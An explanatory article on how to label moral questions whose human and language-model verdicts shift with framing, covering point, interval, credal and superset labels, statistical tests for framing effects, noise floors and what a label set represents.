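# Labelling moral judgments that change with framing: probability intervals, credal sets and candidate verdicts

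## Moral items, frames and the kinds of label they can be given

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with answers, called labels. For most tasks, each label is a single category, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Some moral questions fit that format badly because people answer them differently when the wording changes but the facts do not. Whoever prepares such a question for training can label it with a single answer, a single probability, or a set, meaning either a range of probabilities or a list of answers that remain open.

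No published study seems to have trained a model using sets as labels for moral questions whose answers change with framing. The methods for learning from sets come from weakly supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with incomplete or inexact labels. The moral data come from psychology experiments and tests of language models.

### Items, frames and verdicts

The best-known example is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave a version of it to philosophers and other academics for *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). In their version, experts expect a disease to kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second wording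 describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Under A, 600 people will die. Under B, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that all 800 will.

Of the philosophers who saw the "saved" wording first, 32% chose the risky programme, compared with 79% of those who saw the "die" wording first. These figures combine the disease story with a nuclear accident story of the same design. Among the other academics, the shares were 43% and 83%. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries, shows the same reversal.

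An *item* is a described act or dilemma and the moral question about it. A *frame* is a wording, order or viewpoint that presents an item without changing the morally relevant facts. A *verdict* is the answer a human or machine judge gives to an item. An item is *frame-unstable* if its verdicts differ between frames by more than repetition and sampling noise can explain.

Researchers disagree about which responses count as moral verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count responses to the disease problem as moral judgments, because participants decide what is most appropriate when other people's lives are at stake. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, leaves such tasks out of her survey because she distinguishes choosing a course of action from evaluating its moral status. For labelling, it is safer to ask explicitly whether the act is morally wrong.

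The answer a judge types may also differ from the verdict, because the same answer can lead to opposite outcomes under different framings. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a friend either waits for your word to put down an injured deer or will do it unless you stop him. "No, I won't intervene" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

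"Morally relevant facts unchanged" is harder still, because deciding which facts are relevant requires a moral view. Anyone who thinks that causing a death differs morally from allowing one will treat the two deer stories as two items. Demaree-Cotton raises a similar doubt about viewpoint. In a study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 19% of non-philosophers said there was a duty to shoot one captive to save the others when the agent was "you", and 53% when he was "Jim". She suspects that readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's, which would make the change of agent morally relevant.

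*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) allows a rewritten dilemma to change only the narrator's framing, not the events, actions or outcomes. For example, a rewrite may add a remark that friends all agree with the narrator. The rule is usable but imperfect, since the agreement of friends who know the situation might count as weak evidence about who was in the right.

### One item on a line

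In one trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless Karl turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Demaree-Cotton tabulates an experiment in which Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel showed people several such rescues in different orders, with 25 participants per order. When the most agreeable rescue came first, 32% said that Karl shouldn't, in terms of morality, turn the trolley. When the least agreeable came first, 68% said so. These percentages represent 8 and 17 people, too few to prove much about trolley cases, but they can illustrate how the labels work. In this illustration, "shouldn't" means "wrong", and a line from 0 to 1 represents the probability of that verdict.

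```
probability of "wrong"        0              0.32     0.50     0.68             1
single verdict "wrong"        --------------------------------------------------#
point label 0.50              -------------------------#-------------------------
interval or credal label      ----------------###################----------------
superset {wrong, not wrong}   ###################################################
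```

A *single verdict*, which machine-learning papers call a hard label, is at one end of the range of labels. Dataset makers usually get it by majority vote. There is no majority here, because 25 of the 50 participants said "wrong" and 25 did not.

A *point label*, or soft label, is one probability distribution over the verdicts. Merging the judgments of Karl's case from both orders gives a *pooled probability* of 0.50. An item on which people split evenly under every order would get the same label, although its disagreement is between people and a good part of the disagreement in Karl's case comes from the order.

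An *interval label* gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a verdict. For Karl, the bounds are 0.32 and 0.68. The *width* of the interval is the upper bound minus the lower, which here is 0.36. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, describe a weather forecaster who can't honestly narrow the chance of rain to 60% and so reports an interval of 50% to 70%.

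A *credal label* is a closed convex set of probability distributions used as a training target. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of any two distributions in it. When there are only two verdicts, the probability of one determines the whole distribution, so every credal label is an interval of probabilities (or a single point), and credal and interval labels are equivalent.

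Because the interval is convex, it contains every value between the two observed probabilities, including 0.50 for Karl, which no order of presentation produced. The pooled probability is an average of the frames' probabilities, so it always lies inside an interval that spans them. The interval is therefore always consistent with the point label, though it doesn't single it out. Singh, Chau and Muandet note that the definition of a credal set doesn't require convexity, but they also show why assuming it loses little for their purpose. They prove that two sets yield the same range of expected scores, under every scoring rule and every report, exactly when adding every mixture of their members makes the sets identical. Someone who cares about which probabilities occurred, and not only about decisions, would have to keep each frame's probability alongside the label.

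A *superset label*, also known as a partial label, is a list of candidate verdicts, exactly one of which is normally assumed to be true. In *Disambiguation of weak supervision with exponential convergence rates* (2021), for example, an annotator who sees a caracal but doesn't know the species writes "feline", which stands for the list of all cats. That label is informative because it excludes everything else, such as dogs and cars. For Karl, the list {wrong, not wrong} excludes nothing, so a learner gets no more from it than from an unlabelled item. Superset labels therefore can't mark instability in a yes-or-no moral question. Marking it requires probability bounds or a finer list of verdicts.

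### Three verdicts and the triangle

Suppose the verdicts are "wrong", "optional" (permissible but not a duty) and "required". A distribution is then three probabilities that add up to 1, and it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners are the three verdicts. The closer the point is to a corner, the more probable that verdict.

Demaree-Cotton's table also includes a trolley study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. When the side-track case came first, 94% found turning the trolley acceptable and 34% found it obligatory. When a case of pushing a man off a footbridge came first, the figures were 78% and 11%. If everyone who thought turning the trolley obligatory also thought it acceptable, the distribution over wrong, optional and required is (0.06, 0.60, 0.34) with the side-track case first and (0.22, 0.67, 0.11) with the footbridge case first.

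The most likely verdict is "optional" both times, so a majority vote would not show that the share of people who think the act wrong more than triples.

The smallest credal label that contains both distributions is the straight segment between them. Interval labels give a larger set. The bounds are 0.06 to 0.22 for wrong, 0.60 to 0.67 for optional and 0.11 to 0.34 for required, and they define a four-sided region with the two observed distributions at opposite corners. This region contains points such as (0.22, 0.60, 0.18), which is not a mixture of the two. So with three verdicts, the choice between intervals and a general credal set matters, because intervals give the verdicts' probabilities more freedom to vary separately than the data suggest.

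Width generalises to the largest total-variation distance between any two members of the set, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The segment and the four-sided region both have width 0.23, so width alone doesn't determine a set's shape.

Bounds that an annotator sets by hand can also conflict. If "optional" must have a probability of at least 0.4 and "required" at least 0.3, "wrong" cannot exceed 0.3, even if the annotator gave it a higher upper bound. *CreINNs* (2024) gives a repair that lowers each upper bound to 1 minus the sum of the other verdicts' lower bounds where that is smaller, and raises the lower bounds correspondingly.

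All the simpler labels are special cases of a credal label. *Credal Learning* (Campagner, 2023) sets out most of these cases, and *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) treats both hard and soft labels as sets with one member.

| Label | As a set of distributions | In the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | One member, with all the probability on one verdict | A corner |
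| Point label | One member, any distribution | A point |
| Interval label | Every distribution within the bounds | A region with edges parallel to the triangle's sides |
| Superset label | Every mixture of the listed verdicts | A corner, a side or the whole triangle |
| Credal label | Any closed convex set | Any convex region, with its boundary |

Translating superset labels loses a little. The list {wrong, optional} normally means that one of the two is true, which would put the truth at a corner of the triangle, but the side between those corners also contains an even split. The list is now informative, though, because it excludes "required".

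Some credal labels fit none of the simpler forms. A judge might be willing to say only that "wrong" is at least as probable as "required". This comparison cuts the triangle in half through the "optional" corner, and separate bounds on each verdict can't reproduce it. Campagner gives the example of a doctor who ranks possible diseases without giving them probabilities, and moral judges may well find comparisons easier than percentages too. The least informative label is the whole triangle, which for Campagner means that the annotator knows nothing about the true label. Credal sets are hard to draw for more than three verdicts, and *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that their quantitative evaluation has mostly stayed at three classes for that reason.

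### Prediction, target and loss

In supervised training the model reads an item and outputs a *prediction* p, a probability for each verdict. The label supplies a *target* q. A *loss function* turns the pair into a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the target, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to bring down the average loss over the training data. For targets that are distributions the usual loss is *cross-entropy*:

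H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

Here k runs over the verdicts. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is a close relative:

D(q ‖ p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, which measures how spread out the target is: H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q ‖ p). If the target is fixed, its entropy is constant, so both losses have the same gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Both are smallest at p = q, where the KL divergence is zero and cross-entropy equals H(q). For Karl's pooled target of 0.50, a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.693 (in natural logarithms) and a KL divergence of 0; a prediction of 0.32 has 0.763 and 0.069. When the target is a set, the entropy varies from member to member, so the two losses can be smallest for different members.

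Point labels are a serious alternative to sets. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on majority votes and on the distribution of annotators' answers, using data on textual inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Training on the distributions lowered the KL divergence from the annotators' answers by 32% on average, with no loss of accuracy. Their explanation is that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. That seems right when people disagree about a single presentation of an input, but it doesn't determine which distribution is correct when the distribution changes with the presentation.

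### Where the ideas come from

The philosopher Anna Mahtani finds versions of the idea of using a range instead of a single probability in Keynes (1921), Levi (1974) and Walley (1991), among others. "Credal set" is Isaac Levi's term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each probability function gives one member's opinions and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. In a passage that the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* reprints, Levi argues that someone may make an indeterminate judgment because they see clearly that the evidence makes any exact number arbitrary, not because they are confused. Peter Walley worked out much of the mathematics. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) credits his 1991 book with the proof that every interval of measures has a corresponding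 credal set.

Superset learning developed separately, as a way to use cheap or incomplete annotations. *A Regularization Approach for Instance-Based Superset Label Learning* (2019) cites work going back to two 2002 papers, one by Grandvalet and one by Jin and Ghahramani. Work by Cour and colleagues, by Liu and Dietterich and by Hüllermeier and Cheng followed over the next thirteen years. Credal learning, which trains models on credal labels, brought the two lines of research together; Wang and Chau cite 2021 papers by Lienen and Hüllermeier for the approach. Campagner later proved bounds on the error of models trained this way, and Wang and Chau have since trained classifiers that learn from credal labels and predict credal sets. None of this work considered moral framing.

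### The questions in order

Anyone who wants to label a case like Karl's has to answer these questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Does the verdict shift with the frame, or could chance and ordinary inconsistency account for eight people in one group and seventeen in the other?
2. What does the set stand for: one correct answer that nobody has identified, or a question that has no single correct answer?
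3. Which judgments should fix the bounds, and how much allowance should they make for small samples?
4. Which loss should the model minimise when the target has many members?
5. Which facts about the judges and the frames does the label discard for good?
6. How should a tester score a model that answers with a set, given that the whole line can never be wrong?
7. Does the set do better than the pooled probability at representing an indeterminate moral question, by enough to justify the extra work?

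## Testing whether a verdict really shifts with framing

If two groups see the same item, each in a different frame, their verdicts may differ for reasons other than the frame. One group may happen to be stricter. The same person may also call an act wrong on Monday and acceptable on Thursday after reading the same text. A tester has to rule out both explanations before calling the item frame-unstable.

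Karl's trolley case provides fairly good evidence of an order effect. If order made no difference, randomly dividing the 50 participants into two groups of 25 would split the "wrong" verdicts at least as unevenly as 8 and 17 only about 2% of the time. However, anyone who searches dozens of published comparisons for a large gap will find a few that arose by chance.

### Two invented items

Suppose 150 people judge each of two invented acts. Each person sees one of three frames, chosen at random, with 50 people per frame. The facts are the same in all three frames. The table shows how many people call each act wrong.

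| | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 35 of 50 (0.70) | 20 of 50 (0.40) | 27 of 50 (0.54) | 82 of 150 (0.547) |
| Item 2 | 27 of 50 (0.54) | 27 of 50 (0.54) | 28 of 50 (0.56) | 82 of 150 (0.547) |

Both items have a pooled probability of 0.547. If the frame made no difference, one would expect about 27.3 people in each frame to say "wrong" and 22.7 to say "not wrong". The chi-square test compares these expected counts E with the observed counts O:

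χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum over the six cells (three frames, two verdicts) is 9.1 for item 1. A table of this size has 2 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would give a sum of 9.1 or more about 1.1% of the time. For item 2 the sum is 0.05, and chance alone would give at least that much 97% of the time.

Without such a test, the raw spread between frames is misleading. The standard deviation of one frame's share is √(0.547 × 0.453 / 50), or about 0.070, and the highest of three such shares exceeds the lowest by 1.69 standard deviations on average. So even if framing has no effect, the spread across three frames will average about 0.12 and will exceed 0.23 about one time in twenty. Item 1's spread of 0.30 is above that level. Item 2's spread of 0.02 is smaller than real data usually produce, since three frames with 50 judges each fall within one judge of each other by chance only about one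 time in twenty.

Inconsistent answering doesn't invalidate this test as long as each judge answers only once. Fifty people who waver produce no more variation in the total number of "wrong" answers than fifty people with fixed opinions, if both groups are drawn at random from populations with the same overall share of "wrong" answers.

A dataset with many items needs more caution. Among 1,000 perfectly stable items, about 50 will fail the test by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and about 11 will look at least as uneven as item 1. If the 50 were tested again with new judges, two or three would fail again.

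### How many people change their verdict

The shares giving a verdict in two groups don't determine how many people would change their verdict if they saw both frames. For frames A and B of item 1, anything from 30% to 90% of people might change. For item 2 the two shares are identical, yet up to 92% of people might change, with equal numbers moving in each direction. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) criticise Demaree-Cotton's survey for treating the gap between groups as the proportion of people whose intuitions changed, and concluding that about 80% of intuitions don't change.

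To count the people whose verdicts change, a researcher has to show several frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues count 19 articles that showed both frames to the same people, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong overstate slightly when they describe all earlier work on moral framing as comparing separate groups.

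The chi-square test above no longer applies to such data, because two answers from one person aren't independent. For two frames, McNemar's test compares the number of people who move from "wrong" to "not wrong", u, with the number who move the other way, v:

χ² = (u − v)² / (u + v)

If the same 50 people had judged item 1 in frames A and B, u − v would be 15 and u + v would be between 15 and 45. The test statistic would then lie between 5 and 15, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Cochran's Q test extends the method to three or more frames. Both tests detect only a net shift, though, so item 2 would show no significant shift even if nearly everybody changed their verdict.

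Repeating each frame solves this problem. Suppose that a particular judge says "wrong" with probability a in frame A and b in frame B. Two answers to frame A differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two answers to frame B with probability 2b(1 − b). One answer to each frame differs with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the rate between frames leaves

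(a − b)²

This excess is never negative, so people who shift in opposite directions no longer cancel out. But the flip rate can be only slightly above the repeat rate even when the framing effect is large. If every judge of item 1 had a = 0.70 and b = 0.40, then 45% of the repeated pairs would disagree, and so would 54% of the pairs from different frames. The excess would be 9 percentage points, although the share of "wrong" verdicts would fall by 30 points.

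The calculation assumes that earlier answers don't influence later ones. People who remember what they said an hour ago may repeat it, which is a good reason to leave several days between sessions.

### How often people change without a new frame

The *noise floor* is the rate at which verdicts change when the frame stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, give an estimate for moral dilemmas. They showed 288 people the same six stories twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the agents' names to make people less likely to recognise the stories. In each story, someone could cause one death to save a larger group. People answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with "neither" in the middle.

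The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Of the ratings, 49% changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. A further 11% moved onto or off "neither". So the noise floor is about 14% if only opposite verdicts count as a change, and about 25% if moves onto or off "neither" count too.

The noise floor also varies between items. In one story, a surgeon can kill a patient and use the organs to save five others, and 8% of people reversed their verdict. In another, someone can divert poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, and 20% reversed theirs. A noise floor from one item may therefore be badly wrong for another.

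Some of these people might have had good reasons to change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues) argues that AI systems which learn from people's moral preferences should take account of legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of reasoned change by bringing 241 of their participants back for a third session. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again, which is not what we would expect if they had settled on a better view. People who said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, so they were not just small slips across the midpoint.

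*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a more realistic question and a longer period, asking the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on controversial cases, but only about 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones. The order and layout of the questions varied between sessions, so these rates may include some framing effects and are best read as upper limits on the noise floor.

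Answers changed more often where the choice was close. This makes testing harder, because the items people suspect of being frame-unstable also tend to have the highest noise floors. Repeats of easy items would underestimate the noise floor for these items.

### Equivalent cases side by side

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) shows how hard inconsistency is to interpret without a noise floor. In its main study, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. Much of that 62% could be ordinary inconsistency, since 49% of ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study changed when only the names did. The two studies used different cases and scales, so we can't subtract one figure from the other to estimate the framing effect.

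The participants then judged the cases again. Those who saw the cases on separate screens fully resolved 38% of their inconsistencies, and those who saw both cases of a pair on one screen resolved 52%. Even with separate screens, the group's average inconsistency fell from 5.11 to 3.68 on a 25-point scale. Chance would resolve some inconsistencies, but it wouldn't lower the average for the whole group, so at least some people were reconsidering. Across all the groups, 30% of the inconsistencies stayed exactly the same size.

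Showing judges several cases together can itself change their verdict. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies with 719 participants in total. People who rated two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. People who saw both acts together ranked them the other way round. It therefore seems best to test for frame dependence by showing each frame on a separate screen, and to treat the side-by-side presentation as one more frame.

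### How large framing effects usually are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. In the experiments that gave each description to a separate group, the groups' responses differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50).

The true average effect is probably smaller than d = 0.50. Small studies with weak effects were missing from the published record, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results for the missing studies, the average fell to 0.22. If verdicts are evenly split overall, a d of 0.50 means that roughly 39% say "wrong" in one frame and 61% in the other, while a d of 0.22 means roughly 45% and 55%.

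Fifty judges per frame are too few to detect the smaller effect reliably. They would detect a shift from 45% to 55% only about one time in six, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 390 judges per frame. A test with 50 judges per frame can pick out items like item 1, but an item that shows no detectable shift may still be mildly frame-unstable.

This evidence covers moral items less broadly than the number of participants suggests. Of 243 effect sizes that compared separate groups, 207 came from the disease problem or a variant of it, and researchers disagree about whether answers to that problem are moral verdicts. The effects also varied much more between experiments than sampling error would explain, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular item. Petrinovich and O'Neill had found similar variation earlier, in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*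 (1996), where order affected one series of trolley-type dilemmas but had no major effect on two others.

Hiring experts as judges would probably not make the verdicts more stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects and framing effects were no smaller among philosophers with expertise on the issues in their scenarios.

### Flip rates in language models

Researchers can easily have a language model judge the same case many times. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models from 2024 and 2025, now several generations old, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Each model judged each original post three times, then judged rewritten versions. Surface edits removed a sentence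 or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Viewpoint shifts retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language.

| Model | Three repeat runs not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
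| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

The paper uses the first column of percentages as its noise floor and concludes that the effect of surface edits mostly falls within it, but the columns measure different things. Three runs contain three pairs of answers that could disagree, whereas a flip is judged by one comparison, between a new answer and the majority verdict of the original runs. If only two verdicts are in play and a model gives its less common one with probability q, three runs fail to be unanimous with probability 3q(1 − q). The probability that a single new run differs from the majority of three is close to q when q is small, and never above 2q(1 − q).

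The comparable noise floor is therefore one-third to two-thirds of the published one, or about 3% to 5.5% for the four models together. So surface edits probably change some verdicts. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the rate of verdict changes after surface edits exceeds even the published floor. The rate after viewpoint shifts is well above the floor however one calculates it.

Flip rates also depended on the original verdict. Across all the rewrites, verdicts flipped 54.0% of the time when they blamed no one, 50.6% when they blamed everyone, 29.8% when they blamed the narrator and 8.9% when they blamed the other party. The order of these rates is more trustworthy than their size, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for verdicts that blamed no one. It also reports an overall flip rate of 12.4%, but the four rates imply at least 18%, since 55.6% of the original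 verdicts blamed the other party.

Like people, the models were less stable on difficult cases. On 200 of the posts, the more a model's answers varied over repeated runs of the original, the more often rewriting flipped its verdict. Someone with a limited budget could run one frame of every item several times, then write extra frames mainly for the items whose answers vary. This would miss items on which a model is consistent within each frame but changes its verdict between frames.

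The instructions to the model also affected verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5% of verdicts on a sample of unmodified posts. Asking the model to give its explanation before its verdict changed 22.8%. The prompt therefore has to count as part of the frame when models are the judges.

Training can lower a flip rate without improving the verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it preferred. On ambiguous moral choices from a separate benchmark, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards.

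The trained model's judgment didn't improve on the other tests. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It sided with whichever party told the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt cut order flips even further, to 2.1%, but that model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

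It would be a mistake to choose a model as a judge because it has the lowest flip rate. Such a model may give the same verdict in every order on items that divide people, which would make those items look more stable than they are. It may also still be sensitive to other kinds of framing.

### When a new wording adds evidence

A verdict that changes in response to new evidence isn't frame-unstable, so the Reddit study treats its persuasion edits with caution. Some of these edits add that most people think the narrator overreacted, which raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Others add that the narrator has behaved this way before. Past behaviour is relevant to blame, and a model that ignored it might be judging badly.

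In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. After a small edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he doesn't think he did anything wrong, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. The edit changed no events in the story, but it changed the man's attitude from wondering whether he was overbearing to being sure that he wasn't, and people reasonably take attitude into account.

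The evidence from viewpoint shifts is less clear. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, but the paper acknowledges that a change of viewpoint can affect how responsible or deliberate someone seems. In one third-person version, "my ex" and "he" become "their partner", so the reader no longer learns that the partner was a man. Some of the 24.3% may come from changes like this.

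The disease problem has a similar difficulty. McDonald and colleagues note that some researchers think the two descriptions convey different information. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, where the disease threatens 600 people, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Programme A would then be better under the first description than under the second, and choosing it only under the first would be consistent.

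The question can change as well as the story. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people judged 15 short stories using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning; for example, someone can do wrong without deserving blame. An item includes its question, so changing the adjective creates a new item, and verdicts on the old and new items don't belong under one label.

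One inexpensive check is to ask a separate group factual questions about each version, such as how many people could die under programme A, or whether the narrator regrets what he did. If the answers differ between versions, the rewrite has changed the facts as readers understand them and needs correcting. This check can't settle whether a difference readers notice, such as between causing a death and allowing one, is morally relevant. If annotators disagree about that, they can keep the versions as separate items, which requires more judges but avoids merging answers to two different questions.

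## Deciding what the set stands for

Suppose an annotator decides that Karl's case is frame-unstable and labels it 0.32 to 0.68. Those bounds could describe how people answer, how they would answer after thinking it over, or how likely it is that turning the trolley is wrong. The experiment measured only how people answer. The other two interpretations need extra assumptions and usually different bounds.

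### What the probability is a probability of

The easiest probability to measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person says "wrong" in a particular frame. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) uses a probability of this kind for three collections of texts annotated for moral concerns such as care and fairness. Each text's soft label gives the share of annotators who chose each concern. If two of three annotators see care in a tweet and the third sees fairness, the label is 2/3 for care and 1/3 for fairness.

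With this meaning, both of Karl's numbers are right. Each estimates the share for a different order of presentation, and the only uncertainty comes from the small samples. A model that receives the frame as part of its input can learn a point label for each frame, so it doesn't need a set.

A set becomes useful when nobody can specify which frames the model's users will meet. If a share w of readers see the least agreeable rescue first and the rest see the most agreeable one first, the probability that a random reader calls Karl's act wrong is

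0.68w + 0.32(1 − w)

As w goes from 0 to 1, this probability covers exactly the interval from 0.32 to 0.68. The pooled probability of 0.50 corresponds to w = 0.5 because the experimenters put equal numbers of people in the two groups, but the mix of frames may be different outside the experiment.

An annotator may instead want the chance that a person would say "wrong" after seeing every frame and thinking the case through. The observed shares don't bound this probability. If both orders make people too lenient, everyone might say "wrong" on reflection even though no more than 68% said so in either order. Estimating this probability requires having people reflect, and the result depends on how they do it, as *Fallible but improvable* showed with its two screen layouts.

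The third possibility is the probability that the act is wrong. The share of people who call it wrong is only evidence about that probability, and interpreting it requires a theory of how reliable people are. Suppose that each judge independently gets the right answer 60% of the time, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Seventeen "wrong" verdicts against eight then multiply the odds that the act is wrong by (0.6/0.4)⁹, or about 38, which makes the probability 97%. The other order reverses the count and gives 3%. On this theory, the interval should therefore run from 0.03 to 0.97, which is much wider than the range between the published shares.

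The theory is too simple, because judges who see the same frame are all influenced by it, so their errors aren't independent. Adding more judges in the same frame won't remove an error that the frame causes. But any better theory would also have to convert shares into probabilities of wrongness, so an annotator shouldn't assume the two are equal.

### Two readings of a set

Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, distinguish two uses of sets that share the same notation. An *ontic* set is a complete and correct description of something, such as {English, French} for the languages a woman speaks. An *epistemic* set describes somebody's knowledge, so it shrinks as they learn more. If someone knows only that a president was born in the 1950s, the decade is a set of mutually exclusive dates, one of which is right.

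Moral data can contain both kinds of set. In Falk and Lapesa's collections, an annotator can mark a tweet with both care and fairness. That set is ontic because a text can express both. "Wrong" and "not wrong" exclude each other, so nobody would read {wrong, not wrong} as listing two properties of the same act. As an ontic set, it would have to mean that the act's status is unsettled and that the two verdicts together are the most accurate description available.

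The right reading can depend on the purpose. In *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, Kreiss and Augustin (2021) analysed polls taken before the 2021 German election that let undecided people list every party they were still considering. Two months before the election, 1,311 of 5,076 respondents were undecided, and a week before it, 533 of 4,730 were undecided in a separate sample. To study the electorate, they read the lists ontically and treated being torn between the Social Democrats and the Greens as a political position of its own. To forecast the result, they read the same lists epistemically, since each person would vote for only one party.

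The forecast needed assumptions about how undecided people would split, and the poll couldn't test them. An election produces a result to compare with the forecast, but moral questions have no equivalent. Anyone who reads a moral label epistemically should therefore be able to say what would show which member of the set is right.

The choice of reading also changes ordinary calculations. Suppose that out of 100 acts, an annotator labels 50 {wrong}, 20 {optional} and 30 {wrong, optional}. On the epistemic reading, somewhere between 50 and 80 of the acts are wrong. On the ontic reading, exactly 50 are wrong and 30 have an unsettled status. If someone later discovers that one of the 30 isn't optional, its label shrinks to {wrong} on the epistemic reading, but on the ontic reading the original label was a mistake.

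Measures of spread also depend on the reading. If two items both have the interval 0.32 to 0.68, the variance between their ontic labels is zero because the intervals are identical. Under the epistemic reading, the two true probabilities could be equal or at opposite ends of the interval, so we know only that their variance is between 0 and 0.0324. However, Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, describes a method of comparing interval-valued data that gives the same result under both readings.

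Dubois (2014), in *On various ways of tackling incomplete information in statistics*, gives a warning that applies to moral labels. Imprecise reports about a quantity can count as ontic data if the study is about the people who make the reports, but the results will then describe those people's behaviour and show little about the quantity. Dessert ratings work well as ontic data because the study is about whether people like the dessert, not how much sugar it contains.

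By this standard, the interval from 0.32 to 0.68 describes people's responses to Karl's case well. It would also describe the morality of turning the trolley if wrongness depended on people's responses, as tastiness does. Anyone who rejects that comparison needs a further argument to draw conclusions about the act from the responses.

### Why superset learning needs one true verdict

Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, works out what a learner should do under each reading. The model should reproduce the sets if the data are ontic and *disambiguate* them if the data are epistemic. Disambiguating means using the pattern in the rest of the data to infer which member of each set is probably right. He gives the example of fitting a straight line to observations that are intervals. When one point is chosen from each interval, he considers the choices that lie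 closer to a line more plausible.

The moral equivalent would be a dataset that labels every other case of turning a trolley "not wrong" and labels Karl's case {wrong, not wrong}. A disambiguating learner would predict that Karl's act probably isn't wrong either. That inference is sensible if Karl's case has a right verdict, but if it doesn't, the learner has assigned a single verdict where no right one exists.

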